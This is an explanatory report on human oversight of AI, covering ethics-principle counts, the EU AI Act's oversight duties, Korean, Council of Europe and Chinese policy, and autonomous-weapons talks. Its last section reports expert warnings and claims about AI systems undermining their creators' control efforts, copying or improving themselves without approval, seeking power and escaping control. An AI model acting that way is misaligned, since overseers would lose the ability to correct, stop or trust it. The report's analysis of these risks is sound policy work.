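Rudschies and colleagues at first distinguished principles that a document lists explicitly from those it only implies. They dropped the distinction because the documents were too different in form, and counted both as a "mentioned principle". A heading that reads "Human control" therefore counts the same as an aside about the need for supervision.

Such counts also miss changes in wording. A coder with a single code for human control would probably have marked it present in Google's principles both before and after the company revised them in 2025. The share of companies that mention human control could stay the same even if all of them weakened their wording.

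The 0-1-2 scale used by Schiff and colleagues only partly solves this problem. They score a topic as substantive (2) if a document gives it its own section or principle, or covers at least two of three things: what it means, why it matters and how to put it into practice. To avoid penalising short documents, they also accept a single clear sentence in a one-page code. Such a sentence can score 2 without defining anything, while a passing mention of the same idea in a long strategy scores 1. A company could therefore outscore a government because its document is shorter.

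Schiff and colleagues also recorded how closely each document deals with law, which may be a better guide to whether a principle will have consequences. More than half of the public documents discussed in detail how at least one law applies to AI ethics, compared with about a third of the NGO documents and a fifth of the company documents. The researchers warn that this is an imperfect measure of seriousness, because governments often write such documents to prepare regulation and companies write them for customers. Nobody has combined this measure with mentions of human control to count how many documents connect human control to a legal duty.

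Suzuki also found that most of the 49 companies' guidelines contain no clear plan of action, no definition of what the company requires and no criteria for meeting those requirements. This evidence is from 2023, when companies had had several years to move beyond the short statements of 2018.

One experiment suggests that written principles may not change conduct. As the 2022 chapter by Schiff and colleagues reports, Andrew McNamara and colleagues gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 scenarios that called for ethical decisions. Some participants first received the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body for computer scientists, but their decisions did not differ significantly from those of the others. The experiment tested a profession's general code. A company that builds a stop button into its release process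 may well do better than one that only gives its staff a document, but counting documents would not show this difference.

### Counts after 2019

The collections that compare sectors end in 2019, before UNESCO's recommendation, Microsoft's 2022 standard, the AI Act and AI agents that act for their users with little supervision. Companies may mention human control more often now that European law requires oversight of high-risk systems, but that is a guess. The Hamburg findings are a reason for caution, since the GDPR's right to contest automated decisions did not prompt many companies to mention contestability.

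The more recent *Mapping Ethical Artificial Intelligence Policy Landscape* (Saheb, 2024) used text mining on 57 policy documents from 24 countries, which allows comparisons between national policies but not between companies and governments. No count from 2025 or 2026 appears to separate sectors on human control, and the studies described here don't show whether the share has risen or fallen since 2019.

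A count of laws can compare countries or years, but it can't fill the gap by comparing governments with companies, because only public bodies make law. Green's survey of policies on human oversight is the closest thing to such a count. He also sorted the texts by what they require of the human overseer, which the ethics studies and sector comparisons did not do.

Adding that step would take fairly little work. *AI Ethics Global Document Collection* (Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues, 2020) includes the dataset, its codebook and a list of other concepts that the researchers noticed but did not measure. A researcher could reread the 112 documents and record separately whether each one mentions human control, whether it says who must be able to do what, and whether anyone can enforce it. Extending the collection to 2026 would take more work, because many companies have since rewritten their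 principles and a fair comparison would need both the old and new versions.

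## The EU AI Act: human oversight as a legal duty

Most of the documents in those counts are not legally binding. But the EU AI Act of 2024 requires companies and public authorities to provide for human oversight of certain AI systems. A large company that doesn't can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Article 14 sets out the duties of the "provider", which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and Article 26 sets out those of the "deployer", which uses it professionally. As of December 2026, neither article applied yet, because the EU had postponed both that summer.

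### Which systems need an overseer

Article 14 covers only "high-risk" systems. Some are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, that EU safety law already covers and that need an outside assessment, such as certain medical devices and lifts. Others are high-risk because of their use. Annex III of the Act lists these uses, which include biometrics, education, recruitment, credit scoring, law enforcement, migration and the courts. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives exam scoring and CV-sorting software as examples.

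The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat human involvement as irrelevant to classification, according to the law firm Arthur Cox, because a person at the end of the process doesn't change the system's purpose. Under the draft, an employer therefore couldn't avoid the AI Act by having a recruiter sign the rejections its hiring software produces. For such software, Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) explains, the key consideration is how much the system actually influences the decision. By contrast, Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't apply to a decision if a person takes a real part in it.

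The Act exempts some tools that play a minor role. Addleshaw Goddard gives the example of software that checks a person's completed assessment for departures from their usual pattern of decisions. The draft interprets these exemptions narrowly, and Hogan Lovells notes that systems that profile people cannot use them. Software that ranks job applicants by their personal characteristics will rarely qualify.

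General chatbots may also count as high-risk. If a provider presents its chatbot as suitable for nearly everything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as intended. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows the chatbot ranking CVs. If the provider has properly excluded high-risk uses, an employer that turns the chatbot into a CV screener anyway becomes a provider itself and must meet Article 14.

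### Who must do what

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in intended use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build them into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to take, or do both.

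Whichever it chooses, the provider must deliver the system in a form that gives the overseer five abilities, "as appropriate and proportionate". Suppose a software company sells a tool that scores CVs from 0 to 100. A retailer makes one recruiter the overseer, runs 400 applications for store manager jobs through the tool and interviews the 40 applicants with the highest scores. The left column of the table is based on Article 14. The Act does not specify how to comply, so the other columns give plausible ways.

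| What the recruiter must be able to do | What the software company could provide | What the retailer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the tool's capacities and limits, and monitor it | Instructions stating, for example, that it scores foreign degrees less reliably | Train her on the instructions and show her the results by group |
| Remain aware of automation bias | A screen that asks for her own view before it shows the score | Give her time to read CVs |
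| Interpret the output correctly | The main factors behind each score | Check that she understands what they mean |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | A way to add an applicant to the interview list | Let her do so without a manager's permission |
| Intervene or stop the system safely | A control that halts scoring without losing applications | Keep a manual procedure ready |

The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the retailer's own duties. It must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must tell applicants that it uses the system, and if its own staff are subject to the tool, for instance when they apply for promotion, it must inform them and their representatives beforehand. It must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the tool endangers people's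 health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must suspend the tool and tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay. Unlike the retailer, a city council using the same tool to hire would also have to assess the impact on fundamental rights before first use and describe its oversight measures, as Taylor Wessing explains.

The retailer could do all this and still miss a serious fault. Suppose the tool marks down career breaks and so rejects 30 people, among the 360 it turns down, whom a careful recruiter would have interviewed. If the overseer reads only the 40 CVs at the top, she will find none of them. If she also reads 20 rejected CVs picked at random, she has about an 83% chance of finding at least one and about an even chance of finding two or more, the minimum she would need to suspect a pattern. Article 14 doesn't explicitly require her to read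 any rejected CVs, although the duty to monitor the system could be interpreted as requiring it.

### Two people for a face match

Article 14's two-person check applies to remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in camera footage with a database, but not to systems that only check whether someone is who they claim to be, such as passport gates. Both people must have the necessary competence, training and authority, and must confirm the match separately. Under the Act's preamble, the person operating the system can be one of the two, and a log of both checks could be sufficient proof.

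The word "separately" matters because an officer who sees a colleague's verdict may just follow it. If two officers would each accept a false match 30% of the time and judge independently, both will accept it 9% of the time. If the second officer always follows the first, the figure stays at 30%. Even separate checks will not be fully independent, because the same blurred image may mislead both officers.

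The possible waiver covers police, migration, border and asylum authorities, which are the most likely to use such software. Article 26 partly makes up for this when police search recorded footage for a suspect. They generally need authorisation from a judge or an administrative authority within 48 hours, though not for a first identification based on objective facts linked to the offence. They also may not take a decision with adverse legal effects based "solely" on the match, a word that raises the same difficulty as in data protection law.

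### From the white paper to the Act

The Commission's February 2020 white paper on AI took human oversight from the EU experts' 2019 guidelines and gave examples of how to provide it. A person could review a decision before it takes effect, as when an application for social security benefits is rejected, or afterwards, as with a rejected credit card application. A person could also monitor a system and stop it, as with a driverless car, or engineers could build in limits, such as having the car stop in poor visibility.

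The Commission's proposal of April 2021 made monitoring and stopping a system general requirements. It also required that an overseer be able to reverse a result, but it left out the duty to review particular decisions. The change made one article workable for both exam software and surgical robots, but it dropped the assurance in the white paper's benefits example that a person would consider a rejected applicant's case.

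The Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its position in December 2022, and the European Parliament adopted its position in June 2023. The main changes to the wording came from these two positions.

| Point | Proposal, 2021 | Act, 2024 | Origin of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | "Fully understand" the system | "Properly understand" its relevant capacities and limitations | Both dropped "fully" |
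| Overseers | Competence, training and authority mentioned only in the preamble | Deployers must assign people who have them, and support them | Both made it a duty |
| Stopping | Interrupt the system | Bring it to a halt "in a safe state" | Parliament |
| Face matches | Two people confirm | Two competent people confirm separately, with possible waivers | Parliament added competence; the Council added "separately" and the waivers |
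| Workplaces | No special rule | Employers inform staff and their representatives | Parliament wanted employers to consult, aiming at agreement |

Parliament also failed to keep an article of general principles that would have required that people be able to appropriately control and oversee all AI systems, so the binding duty of oversight applies only to high-risk systems. Parliament did secure a right for people affected by certain high-risk systems to an explanation of the system's role in a decision. An explanation may help a rejected applicant to complain, but it doesn't oblige anyone to reconsider her application.

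Dropping "fully understand" was sensible, because no one fully understands a large neural network and people are likely to ignore a requirement that nobody can meet. The waivers for face matches are harder to defend, because they remove a check where a mistake can lead to someone's arrest.

### New dates and a missing standard

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for high-risk AI systems were due to start. Those duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for products. Legislators blamed late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The Commission had proposed tying the start to the availability of standards and other support, with these as the latest dates, but legislators made the dates fixed. Legal 500's *The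 EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) therefore advises companies not to plan on a further extension.

The Omnibus reduces the reach of Article 14 but doesn't change its text, as the European Commission's consolidated version shows. The Commission can now limit the article for products such as medical devices where other EU law gives at least equivalent protection. The Act's requirements no longer apply directly to AI in machinery, and the Commission must add matching requirements to machinery law by August 2028. Software that only adds convenience or efficiency no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

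The exemption for existing systems may matter more. The European Union has clarified that it covers a type and model, so a company that lawfully sells one copy before the start date can keep selling that model without any of the new duties. A CV tool launched in November 2027 could stay on the market for years, and neither its maker nor the employers using it would have to provide for human oversight. A significant change to the design ends the exemption, so much software will soon lose it, but companies also have a reason to put off improvements. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

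The Omnibus also weakened a general duty to train staff. Organisations must now take measures to support "AI literacy" but no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of it. The separate duty to choose competent overseers for high-risk systems remains, so from December 2027 the retailer can't use the weaker rule to justify assigning oversight to an untrained recruiter.

CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, have been working on standards for the Act since the Commission requested them in 2023. One draft covers logging, transparency and human oversight. The standard will be voluntary, but once the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a provider who follows it meets the requirements it covers. In practice, the standard may therefore determine what "effective" oversight means. The standards were originally due in April 2025,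 and in November 2026 Legal 500 still described the postponement as giving regulators time to finish the necessary standards.

Official guidance is late as well. The draft guidelines on classification came out on 19 May 2026, more than three months after the legal deadline, and William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) notes that they appeared in the same week as the new dates. The consultation closed on 23 June, but the text was still a draft in mid-November. It explains which systems need oversight but leaves the content of the duty to later guidelines. The Omnibus added a requirement that the Commission's later guidelines cover Article 26 as well as Article 14.

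### Weapons and national security

The 2021 proposal excluded AI developed or used exclusively for military purposes. The Council widened the exclusion, and the Act leaves out systems that anyone, whether a ministry or a private contractor, markets or uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The preamble justifies the military exclusion by describing public international law as the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force. States have been trying to agree on such a framework in Geneva since 2014. The EU's most detailed rules on oversight therefore don't cover military AI, the subject that started the debate over human control.

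The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. If the police later use an army's image recognition software to find a suspect, that use falls under the Act. A company that sells the same product to the army and the police must comply for its civilian uses. The national security exclusion is more worrying for civilians than the military one, because governments have considerable freedom to define national security, and an intelligence service may use much the same face recognition as the police without a second person to check the match.

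### Whether the overseer can do the job

An overseer may have every power that Article 14 lists and still not notice a problem. The studies that Green reviewed and the Commission's own experiment with professionals give good reason to expect this, even from trained overseers. Article 14 requires only that the provider enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, although whether they resist it depends heavily on the workplace. A recruiter with ninety seconds for each CV will rely on the score, whatever warning the software displays.

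Defenders of the Act can answer that it uses oversight as a backstop. Article 14 aims in particular at risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements, which *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists as risk management, data governance, documentation, record keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider should find the CV tool's bias against career breaks during testing. This is a good answer about the law's design, but for most uses in Annex III, including hiring, the provider assesses its own compliance, and an outside body may be needed only for biometric systems. If the provider misses the fault, the recruiter is the next person who could find it.

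*EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, quotes a practitioner who complains that people treat human oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about AI once someone looks over it. He has a point about companies, but the Commission's draft guidelines don't treat a system as less risky just because a person is involved.

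Critics also object that nobody has defined "effectively". An inspector could check that the override button exists, that the recruiter attended a course, and that the instructions describe the tool's limits. These checks are easy, but they don't show whether the recruiter ever catches a mistake. Or the inspector could ask for an experiment in which recruiters receive some deliberately wrong scores, and count how many they correct. Microsoft's internal standard already requires a test of this kind in realistic conditions, which suggests that it is feasible. The Act doesn't require one and sets no pass mark. A single pass mark for all systems would make little sense, but the European standard could require providers to run such a test and disclose the result to customers.

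An IAPP article reports that teams asked to prove they have assigned competent overseers point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough. A chart may show who has authority over the tool, but it doesn't show whether that person has ever had the training or time to use it.

The third complaint is that blame can easily fall on the recruiter. When the tool rejects the wrong people, the retailer can say that it appointed an overseer, and the provider can say that it supplied an override. The Act partly prevents this. Its duties and fines fall on the provider and the deployer, and an overseer who approves a bad result does not break Article 14 or 26 by doing so. Her employer can still discipline her, as the Detroit police disciplined a detective after a false face match. Article 26 lists competence, training, authority and support but not time, the condition she is most likely to lack.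 An authority could read "support" as including time, and the Commission's guidelines on Article 26 would be a good place to make this explicit.

### South Korea and the Council of Europe

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, before the EU's high-risk rules applied. Its "high-impact" category overlaps with the EU's high-risk category and includes AI for hiring, loan screening and medical devices. Article 34 requires businesses that offer such systems to provide for "human management and supervision", as well as a risk management plan, explanations where technically feasible, user protection and records. The statute itself doesn't list what overseers must be able to do, as Article 14 of the EU Act does, or require a second person to confirm a face match.

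The Korean duties fall on businesses that develop AI or supply products and services that use it. A retailer that only buys a hiring tool seems to count as a "user", with no duty to appoint a competent overseer. The science ministry can order a business to correct a breach, and the fine for ignoring the order is at most 30 million won (roughly 20,000 dollars). Before the law took effect, the ministry announced that it would not impose fines for at least a year. South Korea requires human supervision earlier than the EU does, but in much less detail, with milder enforcement and much lower fines.

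The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Countries outside Europe can join, and the United States was among the first to sign. Article 8 requires parties to have "adequate transparency and oversight requirements" suited to the context and risk. It omits the word "human", so a public auditor or a regulator could supply the oversight. The explanatory report is closer to the EU's version, since it recommends human oversight where AI makes or substantially informs a decision that affects human rights, including review by a person before or after the decision. This brings back the white paper's idea of reviewing individual decisions, but only in a commentary. The convention binds states, which choose how to deal with risks from private companies, so the retailer would have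 no new duty until its government created one.

All three texts make different exceptions for security. South Korea exempts AI that is used only for national defence or security and that a presidential decree specifies, so the government has to describe what it is exempting. The convention does not cover national defence. For national security, it lets each party decide whether to apply the rules, on the understanding that its activities will respect international human rights law and democratic institutions. A government that relies on this exception largely judges for itself whether it has met that condition. The EU's exclusion contains no such condition, although human rights law still binds its member states.

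## China: AI that must be "controllable"

In policy texts, Chinese officials call for AI that is *kekong*, usually translated as "controllable". The word combines the characters for "can" and "control" and doesn't specify who has control. Officials applied it to foreign technology before AI, and in that earlier sense it had little to do with a person supervising a machine.

### Control over suppliers

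The older phrase is *anquan kekong*, "secure and controllable". According to The China Project's *China and the Eight Guardian Warriors of American tech* (2017), it was put into practice in September 2014 in rules for banks' computer systems. The rules required certain hardware and software to be under Chinese-owned intellectual property rights, come through a "controllable" supply chain and use government-certified encryption. Suppliers also had to run research and service centres in China. Brookings' *China as a "Cyber Great Power"* (2021) reports that Xi Jinping argued for adopting foreign technology only if it is "controllable", while his government dismissed other countries' similar worries about the Chinese company Huawei as a "lame excuse".

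The test of whether a product was "controllable" was about dependence. The state wanted to make sure that no foreign company or government could use a product against China. An American database could fail even if engineers at the Chinese bank running it understood it thoroughly and could switch it off whenever they liked, because the American company might stop the updates or hide a way into the system. A Chinese product that nobody at the bank understood would have had a much better chance of passing.

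This sense is still in use. In April 2025, Xi called for AI hardware and software that China controls independently, according to the official summary of a speech to the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership body. This demand about suppliers was separate from his call for AI that is safe, reliable and controllable, which was about what the technology does.

### From the state's control to the user's

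The second sense appears in the New Generation AI Development Plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in July 2017. Under the plan, the government is to prevent and limit risks to ensure the "safe, reliable, and controllable development" of AI (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017). Control here means the state's control over the development of a technology. The plan also describes AI's role in maintaining social stability as irreplaceable. A surveillance network that the police can fully direct would be controllable in this sense, even though the people it watches have no control over it.

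In June 2019 an expert committee under the science ministry published eight principles for governing AI. One is headed *anquan kekong*, the same four characters as in the banking rules. Translators of AI texts tend to write "safe and controllable", since *anquan* means both "safe" and "secure". The principle calls for systems that become more transparent, explainable, reliable and controllable, and that people can eventually audit, supervise and trace. These are properties of the machine, which its developers would have to build in. Like the older phrase, the principle does not specify who would use these properties.

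The same committee's ethical norms of September 2021 were the first of these texts to give control to ordinary people. Under them, people should have full power to make their own decisions. They may choose whether to accept an AI service, and may leave an interaction or suspend an AI system at any time. The norms also require that AI always remain under human control. They contain separate rules for managing, developing, supplying and using AI. CSET's English translation, *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released*, includes an instruction not to evade one's own responsibilities.

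These rights can't all belong to the same person. A patient may refuse an automated diagnosis or leave a conversation with a chatbot, but a hospital couldn't let every patient suspend the diagnostic system for everyone else. The passage makes most sense if users may refuse and leave, while the operator may suspend the system. The norms don't make this distinction, so a company could give its engineers a stop button and claim to comply with the whole passage.

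The norms are also not binding. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists the *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021) as not enacted. Two binding texts from the same period contain narrower versions of the right to refuse. Under Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, a person can demand an explanation of an automated decision that has a major effect on their rights, and can refuse a decision made solely by automated means. Rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, require services to let users switch off personalised recommendations.

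Article 24 resembles Article 22 of the GDPR, but on its wording it is a right that people must invoke, which is how the European Banking Federation wanted regulators to read Article 22. It also has no exception for contracts or consent. A rejected loan applicant in China who knows that software made the decision may therefore refuse it, even where a European bank could justify the same decision as necessary for the contract. The word "solely" creates the same difficulty in both laws.

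### Whose control the later texts mean

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, addressing it to other governments. In the foreign ministry's English version, organisations that research and develop AI should "ensure that AI always remains under human control". This gives developers a duty but gives users no power over AI, and it doesn't specify which humans should have control. Under the initiative, countries that supply AI abroad should also respect the sovereignty of those that buy it, and no country should use coercive measures to disrupt the AI supply chain. Both points continue China's older policy on foreign technology, which the initiative proposes for all countries.

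Both meanings of "controllable" appear in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which China's national cybersecurity standards committee published in September 2024. Its list of risks includes foreign export restrictions that cut off chips and software, as well as future AI systems that acquire resources on their own, copy themselves and try to take control from people. A government can reduce the first risk by building its own chips, but not the second.

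The framework's most practical advice is that organisations using AI in critical sectors should avoid relying on it entirely for decisions, record the cases in which people reject its decisions, and be able to switch quickly to human or traditional methods after an accident. The EU AI Act doesn't expressly require such a record of rejections. If the record shows no rejections in 10,000 cases, either the system is excellent or the reviewers aren't checking its decisions, and an inspector would know to investigate. The advice is voluntary, though, and the organisation itself keeps the record.

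Version 2.0, from September 2025, adds a principle on trustworthy use and on preventing loss of control. Here "control" means humanity's control over AI, a meaning further from the bank's supply chain than any earlier one.

Rules on human-like AI services followed in 2026. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, had published a draft in December 2025 that was much more concrete than the frameworks. It required companion chatbots to offer an easy way out and to stop when the user asked. If a user spoke explicitly of suicide or self-harm, an employee had to take over the conversation and contact a guardian or an emergency contact. The exit requirement protects the user's control over the service, while the takeover requirement gives control to the provider, even if the user would prefer to keep talking to the chatbot. The regulator has good reasons for both, but "human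 control" refers to different people in each case, and their wishes may conflict.

### Weapons that China would ban

China's papers for the UN weapons talks use the language of human control more often than its domestic policy does, but at first they rejected the usual terms. *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW* (2016) called for a strict definition of the human role, which could not be replaced by "vague concepts" such as "human judgement", the American term, or "meaningful human control", the campaigners' term.

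In its 2016 paper, China also doubted that the weapons could distinguish soldiers from civilians and said they could not make proportionate decisions. It expected them to make war cheaper and more frequent. It argued that national weapon reviews could not solve these problems because they vary from state to state and their results are not binding. China supported a binding protocol similar to the one on blinding lasers.

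Two years later, China defined lethal autonomous weapons by five features. Lawfare observed that this characterised them "very narrowly, with many exclusions". China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) used the same features to describe only the "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, and proposed banning weapons that have all five. The table applies the features to the earlier example of munitions that hunt vehicles over farmland and villages for ten hours, assuming the munitions have fixed software and no radio link.

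| Feature | China's description | The vehicle-hunting munitions |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | A sufficient lethal payload and means | Yes |
| Autonomy | No human intervention and control "during the entire process of executing a task" | Yes |
| Impossibility of termination | Nobody can stop it once it has started | Yes |
| Indiscriminate killing | Kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | No, they attack only what they take for vehicles |
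| Evolution | Learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond human expectations | No, the software is fixed |

The ban would not cover the munitions, even though a commander who launched them could not foresee or stop what they struck. A lethal weapon can have or lack the other four features in 16 combinations, and the ban covers only the one with all four. The paper says the features are "not limited to" these five. If a weapon must have every feature on the list, each addition makes the ban narrower.

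An army also seems to have little reason to want a weapon that meets the fourth condition, since one that attacks regardless of the target would kill its own side as readily as the enemy. The law of war already prohibits indiscriminate weapons. A manufacturer could avoid the third condition, and therefore the ban, by adding an off switch, even if nobody ever had enough information to know when to use it.

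*Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), Gerald Mako's article for the Lieber Institute, makes the same objection on legal grounds. Mako argues that requiring all five features excludes a wide range of weapons, many of which China is developing, and that these weapons may still fail to distinguish civilians from fighters in cluttered surroundings. He adds that responsibility for a strike is harder to establish when a system is highly but not fully autonomous. As a party to Additional Protocol I, China must review new weapons, but outsiders can see little of those reviews. Mako's argument about the list is convincing, though he describes the Chinese position as a demand for "meaningful human control", the phrase the 2016 paper rejected as vague.

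### Why the list is narrow

China gives several reasons for preferring a narrow definition. Much of the technology has civilian uses, so it expects a wider definition to cause more disagreement and make any result less likely. It also argues that the CCW was never meant to prohibit all conventional weapons. The 2022 paper divides an attack into observation, orientation, decision and action, and says that a machine may do one of these alone without causing indiscriminate effects. A reconnaissance drone, for example, may be highly autonomous and kill nobody. China therefore argues that general prohibitions could weaken legitimate defence and limit peaceful uses of the technology.

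China has a good point about reconnaissance, but a definition limited to weapons that select and engage targets would also exclude the drone. The campaigners' proposals and the UN drafts used such a definition without requiring that a weapon be impossible to stop. The worry about disagreement is better founded, given how long the talks had taken.

China's paper sets a demanding standard for "acceptable" weapons. They may be highly autonomous but must be "always under human control", which means that people can suspend them at any time and that the weapons can comply with the law of war. The UN draft of December 2025 did not require that people be able to stop a weapon after launch. The munitions in the table fail China's standard because they have no link through which people could suspend them. They are not "unacceptable" either, and the paper doesn't explain what should happen to weapons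 in neither category.

Such weapons would become acceptable with a reliable link, provided that their use also complied with the law. The control China requires here is mostly the operator's power to stop the weapon. Unlike Article 36, the paper doesn't address how much the operator must know about the area, but it calls on states to provide for "necessary human-machine interaction" throughout a weapon's life and to train the people who use it. Each state would decide on its own measures, so in practice a government would judge whether its own weapons were always under human control.

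China still supports a treaty, but with conditions. In October 2025 its Ministry of Foreign Affairs supported negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature", after states agree on what the weapons are and what the rules should cover. The 2016 paper had already said that a definition had to come before any other discussion, so China's position has changed less than it seems. Mako notes that China abstained when the UN General Assembly's First Committee voted on the committee's 2025 resolution. Varella reports that China was also among the states that insisted on keeping the word "lethal" in the Geneva text. Opponents answered that the law of war doesn't classify weapons by lethality and that autonomous weapons can also injure people or destroy property.

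China's *Working paper* (2025), submitted that November, repeats the principles of "people centered" AI and "AI for good" but doesn't restate the five features. In September 2026, China joined the consensus on the UN group's much broader description of the weapons. Because that description only determines which weapons the text covers, China could accept it and still hold that a ban should apply to very few of them.

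By then Chinese officials were citing the principle of human control to criticise the United States. In March 2026, after reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI, defence ministry spokesman Jiang Bin said all relevant weapon systems must be under human control, according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). He also warned against "giving algorithms the power to determine life and death", as quoted in TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits*. Under the 2022 paper, however, a weapon that chooses whom to kill may be acceptable as long as someone can suspend it. The two countries' leaders have made only one joint commitment on human control, their 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, and it doesn't cover such a weapon.

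## Frontier AI: from control of a decision to loss of control of a system

China's safety framework of September 2025 included a principle on preventing loss of control. By then the phrase was common in policy texts about "frontier" AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Most older texts deal with a person who could change a result but doesn't, such as the bank employee who posts refusals without reading the files. The newer texts deal with people who are unable to direct or stop a system even when they try. At the bank, this would happen if a supervisor switched off the loan software and found it still running on someone else's servers.

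Alan Turing and other founders of computing worried about losing control of AI systems, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Governments took up the concern in 2023.

### From an open letter to Bletchley

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the Future of Life Institute's open letter of 22 March 2023, asked laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. More than 31,000 people have signed it. The letter describes companies racing to build "digital minds" that nobody, including their creators, can "understand, predict, or reliably control", and asks, "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?"

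The letter applies the idea of control to the race, to the models and to civilisation, but control of one does not guarantee control of the others. A company may be unable to control reliably what its chatbot tells customers without humanity losing control of civilisation. Equally, owners might control all their models while a few of them make decisions that parliaments used to make. The letter touches on that second danger when it says that "unelected tech leaders" must not decide such things. It cites the institute's Asilomar principles, but their principle on human control does not address this danger because it does not specify which people may delegate decisions.

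Seven months later, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed on milder wording at a summit at Bletchley Park in England. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) warns of intentional misuse and of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". A system is "aligned" if it pursues what people want it to pursue. The declaration mentions "appropriate human oversight" separately, in a list about AI in general that also includes fairness, privacy and accountability. It does not explain how human oversight relates to the issues of control.

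*The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, welcomed the number of signatories but noted that the declaration does not mention AI takeover. Its phrase "issues of control" could mean anything from a model that ignores an instruction to one that nobody can switch off, and this vagueness probably made the declaration easier to sign. The declaration does say that the harm could be catastrophic. It encourages companies to be open about how they plan to measure and limit dangerous capabilities, but it is not binding.

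### Warnings from Western and Chinese scientists

In October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit, Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first International Dialogue on AI Safety (IDAIS) near Oxford. The resulting statement, which appears in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), warned of "a serious risk that future AI systems may escape human control altogether". The signatories wanted governments to define red lines. Operators would have to immediately shut down any system that crossed one, along with every copy. The signatories did not expect alignment alone to solve the problem, because even aligned systems could "destabilize or disempower existing institutions".

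The second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, set some of the red lines. According to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*, no system should "be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance", or act to increase its own power unduly. The rule on copying and self-improvement is the most concrete demand in the series, since it names specific acts and requires a person's approval for them. But an engineer could satisfy it by approving the system's changes to its own code without reading them, and the system would in effect be improving itself.

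IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from the Venice meeting, warns that "loss of human control" or malicious use of AI could be catastrophic for all humanity. It calls on developers of models above certain capability thresholds to present a quantitative safety case before deployment. This reverses the usual order, in which a supervisor monitors a system already in use and intervenes if it goes wrong.

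In Shanghai in July 2025, the scientists went from making predictions to describing existing systems. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* quotes their claim that some systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that at the World AI Conference, held in the city around the same time, Zheng Nanning, who had briefed China's Politburo, warned of loss of control if AI systems improve themselves recursively.

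The declaration from the 2026 London meeting is mainly about cyberattacks and biological misuse, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The signatories expected people with little technical skill to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They listed loss of control among the challenges to come and said the cyber problem should serve as a warning for these.

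### What would count as loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report*, an expert assessment chaired by Bengio, has the most cited definition of loss of control. The 2025 edition defined it as general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The 2026 edition covers scenarios in which they "operate outside of anyone's control, and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible".

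Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) could not tell from the 2025 wording whether loss of control included cases where recovery was possible but very difficult. They raised this in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* for Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests AI models. The new wording includes these cases, though nobody has quantified "extremely costly". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) supports the definition because it reserves the term for catastrophic cases, which need a different kind of emergency response.

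*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* uses wording close to that of the 2025 version but expressly includes "passively ceding control". Passive loss occurs when people rely on AI for so many decisions that they can no longer do without it, even though no system resists them. The *International AI Safety Report* mentions this form, but its section on loss of control covers only the active form, in which systems undermine the people overseeing them.

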